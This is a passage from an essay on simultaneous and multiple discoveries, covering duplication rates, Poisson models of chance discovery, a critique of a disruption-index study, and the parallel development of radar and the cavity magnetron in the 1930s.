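Rivals who stop once someone has beaten them also affect all the figures. We can see part of this group in the protein data, because many teams record the date they collected their X-ray measurements. Hill and Stein looked for teams that had their measurements but had not yet deposited a structure when a rival published. They found 1,778 such losing projects, compared with 979 in the comparable set of late-stage losses, so including them almost triples the number of beaten teams. The count covers only teams that carried on, usually by widening the project and often by using the winner's structure as a guide,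 because teams that gave up at that stage left nothing in the archive.

The measured rate depends partly on how secretive researchers are. Where they discuss their work openly, the slower team hears early about the other's work and turns to something else, so nobody records a multiple. In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) compared a 1998 survey with Hagstrom's and found that scientists had become more secretive. Only 13 per cent of experimental biologists felt safe discussing their current work with everyone doing similar research. We would expect greater secrecy to produce more completed duplicates, even if discoveries were no riper than before.

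### Important problems draw more searchers

The importance of the inventions probably explains much of the remaining difference between Potter's count and the others. Most patents and papers matter to very few people, while his list contains only inventions that changed the world. If more people work on important problems, those problems should produce more multiples.

Hill and Stein tested whether protein structures expected to draw more citations were more often in a race. They predicted each structure's citations using only facts available beforehand, such as which organism the protein comes from and how many papers had already discussed it, because a race might itself bring a paper attention. Fewer than 6 per cent of the structures with the lowest predicted citations were in a race, compared with more than 10 per cent of those with the highest.

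Other evidence also suggests that more valuable ideas are more likely to be duplicated. Hagstrom found that scientists whose work attracted more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, and Clancy notes that this held after allowing for how much they published. Patents that examiners later used to reject other applications also tended to be more valuable, judging by citations, lawsuits and whether the owner kept paying renewal fees.

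The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, but its size is not. In the protein data, the rate for the most promising targets is not quite double the rate for the least promising, which is too small a difference to explain the gap between 7 per cent and Potter's 38. However, the predictions account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, so the real effect of importance may be much larger than the measured one. Potter's looser definition and lack of a time limit must also explain some of the gap, and nobody has done the count that would separate these causes.

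Scientists' own sense of the competition is a poor guide to how often discoveries are duplicated. When Hill and Stein asked structural biologists about a very promising finished project, the biologists, on average, put the chance of a rival publishing first at 27 per cent. The real figure for comparable projects was about 8 per cent. This weakens Merton's argument that scientists' anxiety about priority shows how replaceable their discoveries are, since they seem to overestimate the risk about threefold. The biologists may have had in mind a looser kind of overlap than Hill and Stein measured, but their anxiety would still be weak evidence of true duplicates.

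### What the rates imply about waiting

The rate of duplication interests us mainly because it helps us estimate how much later an idea would have appeared without the person who published it. Clancy does this with a simple calculation. Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and each year there is a fixed chance *h* that somebody else will publish it. The chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

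If *h* is 3 per cent, the chance that the idea is still unfound after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. If *h* is 10 per cent, which Clancy suggests as a possible figure for an important idea, that chance is 12 per cent, and the average wait for another discoverer falls from about 33 years to 10. With the 0.8 per cent a year from the patent records, the chance that the idea is still unfound after 20 years is 85 per cent. Clancy concludes that if we lost the most important ideas, we would probably rediscover them, but that many minor ones would stay lost.

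The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration. The 3 per cent comes from data, but it is a chance per project, so it is a yearly rate only if a project takes a year. Clancy points out that if research takes two years, the 54 per cent rises to 74. For proteins the correction goes the other way, because the 2.9 per cent covers only the two to six months between deposit and release. If rivals finish at a steady pace, that is equivalent to between 6 and 16 per cent a year, and the chance of a structure staying unsolved for 20 years falls to between 31 and 3 per cent.

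But using one average rate for every idea makes rediscovery look more likely than it is. Suppose that one idea in ten has a 30 per cent chance of discovery each year and that nobody is looking for the other nine. The average is still 3 per cent. After 20 years, though, people will have found nearly all of the popular ideas and none of the rest, so about 90 per cent remain unfound, instead of the 54 per cent that a uniform rate would leave. The real situation is probably somewhat like this, since important problems attract more searchers. The rate may also change with time, as better tools make a missed idea easier to find or as researchers move on and forget it.

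Even an idea with the 10 per cent rate, which would often appear on a list of multiples, would arrive ten years later on average without its first discoverer. Individual inventors can therefore change the date of an invention by years even when multiples are common. In 2026, Potter examined the separate question of how long major inventions actually waited.

Clancy thinks the risk of long delay is greatest for ideas whose importance becomes obvious only afterwards, because few people look for them and a long time may pass if one of those people gives up. Potter is less worried, because his list includes discoveries of that kind, such as electrical induction, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. But the overall rate could easily be high even if the rate for such discoveries is low. Potter admits that his evidence on this is weak, and that a proper test would require splitting the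 list by whether people saw each invention's importance in advance, which he expects to be very difficult.

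## Do the numbers point to genius, ripe conditions or chance?

To tell whether multiples come from ripe conditions or from luck, we need to know how many luck alone would produce. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to work that out in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*.

### Apples picked blindfold

Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men reaching into a tree with a thousand apples, each grasping one at random. Some men get an apple to themselves, while others share one. Each apple stands for a possible discovery, so an apple held by two or more men is a multiple, and an apple that nobody holds is a discovery that nobody makes.

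Each man has 999 chances in 1,000 of missing any particular apple. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. More generally, if people work independently and make each possible discovery *m* times on average, the chance that nobody makes a given one is close to e^(−m), where e is about 2.718. The chance that exactly *n* people make it is close to e^(−m) × mⁿ/n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. This is the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for unlikely events that have many opportunities to happen.

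In Price's example *m* is 1, so 37 per cent of the possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37 per cent have one, and 26 per cent have two or more. Historians can count only the discoveries that someone made, and about 42 per cent of those are multiples. Chance alone can therefore produce many multiples.

The calculation also works backwards, from the share of multiples to *m*:

| Average times made (*m*) | Never made | Made once | Made more than once | Multiples as a share of those made |
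|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

Researchers have found a share of roughly 3 per cent for ordinary scientific projects, which implies that people missed about 94 per cent of what they could have discovered in the period. Potter's 38 per cent, for major inventions, implies that they missed about 41 per cent. But the 3 per cent figure covers a much shorter period, and other teams may well find most of what was missed over the next few years.

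The last row shows roughly what near-inevitability would look like. If people picked at random and made 95 per cent of the possible discoveries, about 84 per cent of those they made would be multiples.

### Opposite readings of the same curve

In 1978, Simonton tested Price's suggestion on the lists by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. According to Simonton's own summaries, in *Abstracts 1-199*, the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in the number of discoverers per multiple. Simonton concluded that every discovery has a large risk of never happening, and that progress is "to a large measure indeterminate".

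Kelly uses the same result to argue that discoveries are inevitable. He takes the Poisson curve to mean that who discovers what is essentially random, so discoverers are interchangeable. But Simonton is right that multiples can be common without any one discovery being inevitable. Price's apple pickers are interchangeable, and they still leave more than a third of the apples on the tree.

In 1979 Simonton also tested chance against two other explanations, genius and the zeitgeist (the spirit of the times). Using his own list of multiples and data on 789 scientists and inventors, he looked at whether the more eminent people took part in more multiples and were more often first. Chance did best and the zeitgeist second, though he ended by combining parts of all three theories.

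The word "chance" can mislead here, because it suggests lucky accidents such as Alexander Fleming's discovery of penicillin, and a Poisson pattern doesn't require any. If a thousand people each chose a problem for excellent reasons and solved it by strict logic, but chose independently of one another, the counts would look the same.

In *Creativity in Science*, Simonton (2004) retells how the psychologist Herbert Simon asked eight colleagues at lunchtime, all good applied mathematicians, for a smooth function to fit data that followed an exponential curve for large values and a straight line for small ones. Within minutes, five of them found Max Planck's formula for the radiation of a hot body, without knowing what the data were. This is some evidence that solving such a problem doesn't require genius, but Simon had already chosen the problem and told them what kind of answer to look for.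 He also didn't ask them to explain the formula. Planck's explanation, that matter emits energy in discrete amounts, took Planck another two months and is the main reason people remember his work.

### How well does the curve fit?

Merton's list has 264 multiples. Price's model, with a thousand apples, also produces 264, but anyone can match the total by choosing a suitable number of apples. The real test is whether the model also matches how many multiples had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on.

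| Independent discoverers | Random picking, 1,000 apples | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | Fewer than 1 | 11 |

The random model matches Merton's data well for discoveries with few discoverers but poorly for those with many. It predicts almost no discoveries with six or more discoverers, yet Merton has eleven. Simonton's own list fits much better. With *m* at about 0.76, the formula predicts 443 discoveries with two discoverers (he found 449), 111 with three (104), 21 with four (18) and 3 with five (7).

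Some of the excess in Merton's list may come from how people compile such lists, since historians are more likely to notice a discovery with seven claimants than one with two.

It's much harder to estimate how many possible discoveries nobody made. The lists include only discoveries with at least two discoverers, so we have to extrapolate the share that nobody made from the relative numbers with two, three and four. If we choose *m* to match the average number of discoverers in each list, the estimated share is 25 per cent for Merton's list and 47 per cent for Simonton's.

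In 1986 Simonton built six computer simulations that added complications to the simple model, such as researchers hearing of each other's successes and failures, and some discoveries being more likely than others. All six produced the same pattern of discoveries made two, three or four times, but they differed in how many discoveries nobody made, which Simonton calls "nulltons". Adding a thousand discoveries that no one could make wouldn't change the list of multiples. So his estimate that people miss over a third of possible discoveries depends on the simple model being right, which the lists can't confirm.

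### News and unequal chances

Unlike Price's blindfolded men, scientists hear about each other's work. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner based their 1983 challenge to the Poisson model on this difference. According to Simonton, they preferred a model with "negative contagion", in which each success makes a further one less likely because news of it discourages rivals.

Simonton replied that the data barely distinguish the two models. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. Negative contagion would make the variance smaller than the mean. But in all three lists the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction, as if each success made another slightly more likely.

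This answers their particular model well, but it doesn't show that news has no effect. Because the lists leave out rivals who gave up, they probably understate how many people would have made each discovery and overstate the share missed.

The speed of news also affects how close together duplicate discoveries are. Price's model doesn't include time, so it can explain why two people make the same discovery but not why they make it in the same year. Simonton found that adding communication to the model makes the surviving multiples roughly simultaneous. Independent duplicates can be up to ten years apart if news takes ten years to spread, but no more than a week apart if it takes a week. Kelly reports that the gap between the first and last discoverers of a multiple has shrunk over the centuries. Faster news would shorten that gap even if conditions were no riper than before.

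The slight positive contagion that Simonton found may not be contagion at all. The same distribution appears if some discoveries are simply easier, or attract more searchers, from the start. Suppose that half of Price's apples hang low and get 1.8 hands each on average, while the other half hang high and get 0.2. The overall average is still 1, but the results change:

- The share that nobody picks rises from 37 to 49 per cent.
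- Multiples rise from 42 to 55 per cent of the apples that somebody picks.
- About five apples in a thousand have six or more hands on them, instead of fewer than one.

Unequal chances therefore produce both more multiples and more misses, because many of the extra hands reaching for low apples grab one that somebody already holds. Men pick about 83 per cent of the low apples and only 18 per cent of the high ones. We could reasonably call the low ones close to inevitable, but we could not identify them from the average for the whole tree.

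Mathematics has examples of both kinds. Whitty describes "unlocking" ideas that put a result within many people's reach. Around 2003, three independent proofs appeared of one theorem about algebraic structures called Moufang loops. All three relied on a 70-page classification from 1987. By contrast, Tom Fowler proved a conjecture about colouring networks in his 1998 dissertation using difficult methods that only a small, well-coordinated group had mastered. Whitty thinks a second proof that year was very unlikely, although two sets of mathematicians had independently made the conjecture about twenty years earlier.

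### Do papers that displace the same reference make the same discovery?

In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), the largest recent challenge to the Poisson model, Li, Lin and Wu report that a few discoveries have far more discoverers than random picking would produce. They find this long tail in Merton's list, in a larger list they attribute to Simonton, in the protein archive, and in a new set of 624 multiples from a database of over 40 million journal articles. They take this as evidence against the Poisson model, which they attribute to Merton, but still think he was right that discoveries are inevitable.

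To find the new multiples they use the disruption index, *D*. For any paper, they count the later papers that cite it but none of its references (*Nᵢ*), those that cite both (*Nⱼ*), and those that cite only its references (*Nₖ*). Then

*D* = (*Nᵢ* − *Nⱼ*) / (*Nᵢ* + *Nⱼ* + *Nₖ*).

*D* is high when later authors cite the new paper and stop citing the work it built on. On average, the most-cited reference gets about 40 per cent of the citations to that earlier work, so Li and colleagues interpret a high *D* as a sign that the paper has displaced that reference. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a *D* above 0.2, looked for those that had displaced the same reference, and treated them as multiples.

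The method works for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. Both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper, and in 1936 they independently proved that no general procedure can decide whether any given statement of formal logic is valid. But "displace" is an odd word even in this case, because Gödel's theorems are as important as ever.

Li and colleagues' other main example is weaker. They say that in 1953 Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But the two pairs' work was not independent. Watson had seen one of Franklin's X-ray photographs, Crick had read a report of her measurements, and the two pairs' papers came out in the same issue of *Nature*.

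The pairs of papers that they print suggest a more general problem, which is that a paper's most-cited reference is often a tool or background reading rather than a rival solution:

- Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz announced a planet orbiting a sun-like star in 1995, and their top reference is a survey of double stars. Someone could displace that survey by publishing a better one, without finding a planet.
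- The 1985 paper on the ozone hole has as its top reference a theoretical paper on air movements in the upper atmosphere. A better theory of those movements would not be a second discovery of the hole.
- Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced simulated annealing, a method for finding good solutions to hard problems, in 1983. It builds on a 1953 algorithm by Nicholas Metropolis and others. Vlado Černý independently invented the same method, which makes it a real multiple, but W. K. Hastings had also built on the 1953 algorithm in 1970, to solve a different problem in statistics. Sharing that reference can't separate Černý's work from Hastings's.

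The index can also miss real displacements. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, largely replaced an older kind of neural network called the LSTM. Yet the 2017 paper that introduced it has a *D* of only 0.03 in their table, far below the cut-off.

Li and colleagues defend the measure by showing that highly disruptive papers share a field label with their top reference 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for papers paired at random. Scientists mostly cite work in their own field, so this test is very easy to pass. Comparing disruptive papers with papers that displaced nothing would be more useful. Two papers can also share the label "molecular biology" and have almost nothing else in common. Li and colleagues used a language model to help identify the multiples, but in the prompts they print, they ask it whether a paper's advance was in theory or method,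 not whether two papers made the same discovery.

Even if all 624 sets were real multiples, they would not support the subtitle's claim that breakthroughs are "multiple, not singular". The average set would need about ten members for half of the 12,564 papers to belong to one.

The long tail is more believable, because Merton's list also has one and doesn't depend on the index. But unequal chances are enough to explain the tail, and they also mean that people miss more discoveries than the simple model predicts. The tail is therefore poor evidence that breakthroughs in general are inevitable.

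### Merton's geniuses

Merton complained, in a passage Whitty quotes, that the choice between genius and social conditions was a false one. He held that every discovery is a potential multiple and that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists. If so, great scientists should take part in more multiples than others, because they make more discoveries for other people to duplicate.

Merton's best example was the physicist Lord Kelvin, whom he counted in 32 multiples. It took 30 other scientists to duplicate those discoveries. (Kelly gives Kelvin 30 multiples, perhaps by confusing the two numbers.) The comparison is a little unfair to the other 30, who included Hermann von Helmholtz and Lord Rayleigh and made many discoveries that Kelvin did not. But it shows how one person can be very hard to replace overall even when someone else made each of the same 32 discoveries.

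Kelly compares discovery to a lottery in which the greatest discoverers buy lots of tickets. That would explain why eminent scientists take part in more multiples, but they may also be better at choosing tickets. Simonton points out that some scientists seem consistently luckier than others, and suggests that part of genius is the ability to exploit chance.

Merton's view does not support the claim that ability has little effect on when discoveries are made. On his view, a genius does the work of many ordinary scientists, so losing one would delay some discoveries. The University of Turku essay also concludes that geniuses speed up progress, even though they are not indispensable.

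Price's apples give a rough idea of how much extra ability would add, if we treat it as giving everyone more hands. Doubling the number of hands raises the number of apples picked by a percentage equal to the share previously missed. The gain is 94 per cent when *m* is 0.06, 37 per cent when *m* is 1 and 5 per cent when *m* is 3. Extra ability therefore adds most where multiples are rare. But it also makes multiples more common. When *m* rises from 1 to 2, their share of discoveries rises from 42 to 69 per cent. A field full of brilliant people would produce a very long list of multiples, so such a list is not proof that brilliance doesn't matter.

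## Why did about eight nations develop radar in the 1930s?

Raymond Watson's *Radar Origins Worldwide* (2009) lists eight countries that developed radar independently before the Second World War: the United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union, Japan, the Netherlands, France and Italy. Hungary followed early in the war, and four Commonwealth countries worked from British information. The eight all kept their work secret, and most thought nobody else had radar, so copying can explain little of the clustering. Chance can give one invention several inventors, but it doesn't explain why eight countries would build the same device within a few years of one another. Something must have made radar feasible for all eight, or made them all want it, at about the same time.

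### How an echo gives a distance

A radar sends out a radio wave and picks up the small part of it that an object reflects. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), and the wave has to go out and come back. If the echo returns after *t* microseconds, the distance in metres is therefore

*d* = 150 × *t*.

An echo from an aircraft 27 kilometres away takes 180 microseconds.

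To time the echo, the operator needs to know when the wave left, and the simplest way is to send a short pulse. A continuous transmission can reveal a moving object, because the reflected wave mixes with the direct one and makes the received signal fluctuate. But a simple device of this kind doesn't measure distance, so historians who require ranging as well as detection don't count it as radar.

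The pulse has to be short, because the transmitter drowns out any echo while it is on. A pulse of 10 microseconds hides the echo from anything within 1.5 kilometres. The pulse also has to be strong, because the wave spreads out on the way to the target and again on the way back. The strength of the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance, and doubling the range takes 16 times the power. In 1935 Arnold Wilkins, a British government radio scientist, calculated that detecting aircraft at a useful distance would take about 100 kilowatts, while his laboratory's pulse transmitter produced about one.

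A pulsed radar needs five main things, and engineers had developed all of them for other purposes:

- Pulse timing came from research on the ionosphere, the electrically charged layers of the upper atmosphere that reflect short radio waves. British researchers measured its height in 1924, and Invention & Technology's *The Road To Radar* describes how Gregory Breit and Merle Tuve in Washington did it a year later by timing the echoes of pulses.
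- Powerful transmitter valves (vacuum tubes) came from short-wave broadcasting and telegraphy.
- Fast receivers, which can amplify a pulse of a few microseconds without smearing it, depended on new amplifying valves with several grids. For wavelengths under a metre, the American company RCA made a very small valve called the acorn.
- The display was a cathode-ray tube, on which a moving spot marks the passage of time and jumps when an echo arrives. Wilkins's superior, Robert Watson-Watt, had used such tubes since 1923 to find the direction of lightning.
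- Directional aerials came from short-wave communication. One of the best known was the work of Hidetsugu Yagi and Shintaro Uda in Japan in the 1920s.

Several countries even bought the same parts. The German firm GEMA used transmitter valves from Philips in the Netherlands and acorn valves from RCA, and the Dutch and Soviet teams also used acorn-type valves. Like Hall and Héroult, the radar teams worked separately but used the same existing technology.

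### Eight countries and their dates

| Country | First echo detected | First pulsed set | Its wavelength | Main sponsor | First operational use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1922 (ship), 1930 (aircraft) | December 1934 | 5 m | Navy | 1939 |
| Germany | 1904 and June 1934 (ships) | May 1935 | 52 cm | Navy | By September 1939 |
| Britain | February 1935 (aircraft) | June 1935 | 50 m | Air Ministry | 1938 |
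| Soviet Union | January 1934 (aircraft) | 1936 | 4 m | Army and air defence | 1940, with an unpulsed set |
| Italy | 1933 (nearby moving objects) | About 1937 | 1.7 m | Navy | 1941 |
| France | 1934 (aircraft) | Late 1937 or 1938 | 16 cm | A radio company, then air defence | 1939–40 |
| Netherlands | 1935 (a large plate) | 1938 | 1.25 m | Philips and the armed forces | 1940 |
| Japan | 1936 (aircraft) | 1941 | 3 m | Navy | November 1941 |

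Many of these dates can be disputed. Watson used hundreds of sources and found that they often conflict over dates and credit. Much of the disagreement is over which event counts as the invention, as it was with aluminium and the telephone.

*New Eye for the Navy* (Allison 1981) describes how Robert Page, an engineer at the US Naval Research Laboratory, tested pulse radar in December 1934 on a small aircraft flying up and down the Potomac. The pulses lasted 10 microseconds and the aircraft was about a mile away, so each echo began to arrive just as the pulse ended. Page saw only a confused mixture of the two on his screen, and took a couple of days to get over his disappointment. It would have been easier to find the aircraft by looking or listening, but the test had picked up an echo. Watson counts the laboratory's equipment as the first that could both detect a target and measure its distance.

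Watson ranks Britain second and Germany third in developing radar. But GEMA's pulsed set detected echoes from woods across a bay in May 1935, about a month before the British set first detected an aircraft, on 17 June. Germany ranks second if detecting woods is enough, but third if the set had to track ships reliably.

British accounts often start with an experiment near Daventry, which *The Cavity Magnetron designs which enabled WW 2 microwave radar* (Grant, 2024) dates to 26 February 1935. Wilkins set up a receiver some miles from a BBC transmitter and recorded the change in the signal as a bomber flew past. APS's *Sir Robert Watson-Watt* calls this the first practical radio system for detecting aircraft. That description is generous, since the system couldn't measure distance and the French and the Russians had already detected aircraft by similar means.

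Some disputes over dates may come from misprints. The French engineer Henri Gutton proposed a radio detector for ships in April 1934, and *The Cavity Magnetron* (Blanchard, Galati and van Genderen, 2013) dates the patent to July 1937. But it gives the date to show that Gutton was ahead of a British memorandum of February 1935, and other accounts put the patent application in 1934, so 1934 is probably right.

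### Did published science set the date?

The historian Henry Guerlac thought several nations developed radar at about the same time because they needed only a fairly simple change to put a "widely-known scientific technique" to military use. The technique was Breit and Tuve's, and scientists in many countries had read about it. *To See the Unseen*, a NASA history of radar astronomy, quotes Guerlac and goes further, treating radar less as a simultaneous invention than as a result of the global nature of radio research.

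In Britain, radar grew out of research on the ionosphere. Watson-Watt's station at Slough had used pulses to study the ionosphere for years, and his proposal to the Air Ministry used the same method. His team had a working pulsed set less than four months after the Daventry experiment.

Guerlac's explanation does not account for the delay. Breit and Tuve published their method in the mid-1920s, but nobody applied it to aircraft until 1934. The American navy's experience shows that knowing the method did little by itself. Leo Young and Lawrence Hyland, two of its radio engineers, had built the pulse transmitter that Breit and Tuve used. In 1930 Hyland noticed that a passing aircraft disturbed a radio signal. The navy's laboratory then spent more than three years on continuous waves before Young suggested trying pulses. If the idea followed easily from ionospheric research, these men should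 have had it long before anyone else.

*The Road To Radar* also mentions a more recent cue, a 1933 article from the Bell Telephone laboratories on detecting planes. But the American navy had already known of the effect for three years, and the physicist Rudolf Kühnhold, who started the German work in 1933, came to it from trying to locate ships more accurately with underwater sound. Published science probably explains why the radar sets were so alike better than it explains their timing.

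### Parts and bombers

Better valves and cathode-ray tubes arrived at about the right time, and short-wave radar was held back by a lack of transmitter power until a stronger valve became available. Kühnhold's first attempt, at a wavelength of 13.5 centimetres, failed with a transmitter that produced a tenth of a watt. GEMA then bought a Philips valve that produced about 70 watts at 50 centimetres, and within the year the company was getting echoes from ships and aircraft.

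Britain largely avoided the problem by using long waves. Its first pulsed set worked at 50 metres and its coastal stations at 10 to 13 metres, where powerful transmitters were already common. A good aerial has to be large compared with the wavelength, so the coastal stations hung theirs from steel towers 110 metres high. Ships and aircraft can't carry such towers, so the valves probably set the timing of radar for ships and aircraft, but not of coastal radar. With a strong enough motive, someone could probably have built a crude coastal set several years before 1935, although the displays and receivers of the 1920s would have made it harder.

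Britain developed radar because it needed earlier warning of bombers. The existing method was to listen for them, but sound takes 44 seconds to travel 15 kilometres. A bomber flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers that distance in three minutes, so listeners lost about a quarter of the warning time before they heard anything, and they would lose a larger share as aircraft got faster. In air exercises in the summer of 1934, bombers "destroyed" the Air Ministry and the Houses of Parliament, and the defenders intercepted few of them. Germany was rearming, and the Geneva disarmament conference had collapsed. The Air Ministry even offered £1,000 for a ray that could kill a sheep at 100 yards. When one of its officials asked Watson-Watt about death rays, he replied that radio detection was a less unpromising problem.

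In 1931 two British army researchers, W. A. S. Butement and P. E. Pollard, wrote a memorandum on detecting ships with pulses at a wavelength of 50 centimetres and did some preliminary experiments. The War Office ignored the memorandum. Watson-Watt's 1935 proposal, by contrast, soon received £12,300 for the first year. Butement and Pollard might have failed even with support, because transmitters at 50 centimetres were so weak in 1931.

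But fear of bombers poorly explains some of the other starts. Kühnhold wanted to find ships for the German navy. The liner *Normandie* carried Gutton's detector in 1935 to warn of obstacles, and newspapers described it (Luscombe, 1995, *Who "Invented" Radar?*). The United States faced no bombing threat and, as Allison says, spent very little on defence research, yet it ran the first pulse test. The historian Sean Swords argued that fast long-range aircraft would have led to radar even without a war, because they needed better navigation. That seems right, but peacetime development might have been much slower.

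### Two early starts

Two earlier discoveries help to separate these explanations, because nobody followed them up.

In 1904 the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device that rang a bell when it picked up a radio echo from a ship. It worked at up to 3 kilometres, and Hülsmeyer hoped to reach 10. He had no valves, so he produced radio waves with a spark and detected them with a coherer, a tube of metal filings that conducts when they reach it. The device gave only a direction, although he patented a way to estimate the distance by tilting the beam from a tower. Naval authorities were not interested.

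Hülsmeyer's work shows that the basic idea of radio detection existed thirty years before radar, but his work had no visible effect on what came later. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Gutton had never heard of him. Hülsmeyer failed mainly because his parts were too weak, since without valves he could not amplify a faint echo. Lack of demand mattered less, because ships did collide in fog and an effective warning would have been useful.

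According to the Naval Research Laboratory's history, two American navy engineers, Albert Hoyt Taylor and Leo Young, were testing a 5-metre transmitter in September 1922 when they noticed that a wooden ship on the Potomac interfered with the signal. They suggested using the effect to detect ships, but the navy did nothing. Guglielmo Marconi had proposed much the same thing in a public address in New York that June, and nobody seems to have acted on that either.

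Taylor and Young had valves, and their equipment could detect a ship. In 1930 the same group detected an aircraft with a similar arrangement. This case therefore counts against weak parts as the whole explanation, and against the lack of a published cue. Allison calls the episode a failure to start a radar programme when the opportunity first arose. The navy didn't want the device enough to pay for finding out what it could do. It probably lost less than the full twelve years to Page's test, because the pulse method came only in 1925 and a ranging set built then might not have been good enough to find aircraft.

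Demand best explains why so many governments funded radar in the same few years, while better parts made it practical on ships and aircraft. But the shared timing doesn't show when radar first became possible, which was probably several years before anyone built it. The American delay was partly due to money and partly due to the engineers, who had built a pulse transmitter but took years to see that they should use one for radar. A more imaginative group might have seen this sooner.

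Demand is an easy explanation to apply too broadly, but for radar the records show what changed in Britain between 1931 and 1935, and funding followed quickly.

### Similar dates, different radars

The American and British pulse tests were only six months apart, but the two programmes soon differed greatly. According to ETHW's *Birth of Radio Location in the United States Navy*, Page got a second engineer on 22 November 1935, after the navy had raised the project's priority. The next month the British Treasury approved £60,000 for five coastal stations. After a successful air exercise in 1937, it provided £10 million for a full chain, called Chain Home, which began regular operation in 1938. The American navy tried its first fully operational set on a battleship in 1939 and had installed 79 sets by eleven days after the country entered the war.

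Germany had more precise equipment than Britain. At a demonstration in September 1935, GEMA's set measured distance to within 50 metres and direction to within a tenth of a degree. Britain's Chain Home was typically off by about a kilometre in distance, and its bearings could be off by as much as 12 degrees. But the British built a network of stations that could warn fighters in time, which required only a rough position. Watson reports that Hitler considered radar defensive and gave priority to producing offensive weapons.

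The Soviet Union's first system in service used continuous waves. A truck carried the transmitter, and two receivers stood 40 kilometres apart, so the system could detect aircraft crossing a line but could not measure their distance. Soviet researchers knew about pulses, but in 1937 Stalin's purge stopped the work in Leningrad, and a court sentenced one of its leaders, Pavel Oshchepkov, to ten years in a labour camp.

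Poor coordination slowed other countries. In 1935 the head of the American army's signal laboratories was apparently unaware that the navy had already got echoes with pulses. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) attributes American slowness partly to this division of work, and reports that the Japanese army and navy programmes did not cooperate for almost the whole war. Quiroga (2018), in *Primeros desarrollos de tecnología radar*, compares five of the countries and concludes that each developed its own "socio-technical style", because technology and society shaped each other.

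The absence of one team would delay the first device much less than it would delay a large system built around it. The gap between the first two pulse tests suggests that the world would have had radar within months even without one of those teams. But if Britain had not started in 1935, no other country could have given it a working coastal chain by the summer of 1940, when it needed one.

### The cavity magnetron

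Swords ends his *Technical History of the Beginnings of Radar* before the cavity magnetron, the valve that made powerful radar possible at wavelengths of about 10 centimetres. The magnetron was also a multiple invention, built by people in at least three countries.

The British wanted radar with a shorter wavelength for their night fighters. Their airborne sets used 1.5 metres, and an aerial small enough for an aircraft couldn't focus such long waves into a narrow beam. Some of the energy went downwards, and the huge echo from the ground hid any aircraft further away than the fighter's own height. A small aerial can produce a narrow beam at 10 centimetres, but the valves of the time gave only a few watts at that wavelength, and Mark Oliphant, who led the physicists at Birmingham University, asked for a kilowatt.

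A magnetron has a cathode in the middle that gives off electrons and an anode around it that attracts them. A magnet bends the electrons' paths so that they circle the cathode. In a cavity magnetron, the anode is a metal block with several hollows in it. As the electrons sweep past the openings, they build up waves in the hollows, much as air blown across a bottle makes a note, and the size of the hollows sets the wavelength.

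| Inventors | Date | Result | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arthur Samuel, Bell Laboratories | 1934 | Patent for a four-cavity design | No high-power version |
| N. F. Alekseev and D. D. Malyarov, Leningrad | 1936–37 | 300 W at 9 to 10 cm | No known use in Soviet radar |
| Yoji Ito, Shigeru Nakajima and colleagues, Japan | April 1939 | 500 W at 10 cm | Little production |
| John Randall and Harry Boot, Birmingham | February 1940 | 400 W at 9.8 cm | 100 kW in pulses by September 1940, then mass production |

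Randall and Boot were the last of these, and their first valve was less powerful than the Japanese one. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and its Introduction into Canada*, thinks they almost certainly didn't know of the earlier work. They also didn't set out to meet Oliphant's target. The rest of the group was working on the klystron, which Oliphant had seen in America. It was a different microwave valve, with hollow resonators. Randall and Boot had little to do, and wanted a source of waves to test some detectors. In one afternoon in November 1939 they worked out how to combine the klystron's resonators with the shape of the magnetron.

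When Nakajima visited the Science Museum in London in 1953, he at first couldn't tell the British valve from his own. Blanchard and colleagues think cavity klystrons probably inspired the various designs. That could be true of the later designs, but Samuel applied for his patent in December 1934, about nineteen months before the klystron patent application they cite.

Historians disagree about whether anyone in Germany worked on cavity magnetrons. Redhead writes that nobody did, but Blanchard and colleagues show German patent applications for the device from 1935 and 1938. They also mention a wartime German report that traced the principle to Soviet work published in 1936, although Redhead dates the first Soviet publication to 1940. The Germans may have had the idea but never built a powerful magnetron, since the one they found in a crashed British bomber in 1943 astonished them.

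### What was different about the British valve?

Part of the difference was in the design. Randall and Boot made the anode block part of the wall of the vacuum chamber, which made cooling easier and let the poles of the magnet sit closer together. The Soviet and Japanese teams had put theirs inside a separate container.

But the largest improvements came after Birmingham gave the design to the General Electric Company (GEC) in April 1940. Eric Megaw's team there sealed the valve, so that it no longer needed a vacuum pump, and ran it in short pulses at very high voltage. Megaw also replaced the thin wire cathode with a thick one coated in oxide, an idea from France, where Gutton had found that an oxide cathode could survive in a magnetron and supply far more current. This solved the problem that had stopped the Soviet team, which could not raise its magnetron's power without burning the cathode.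 Gutton's colleague Maurice Ponte brought two of the French valves to GEC in May 1940, just before the German army broke through.

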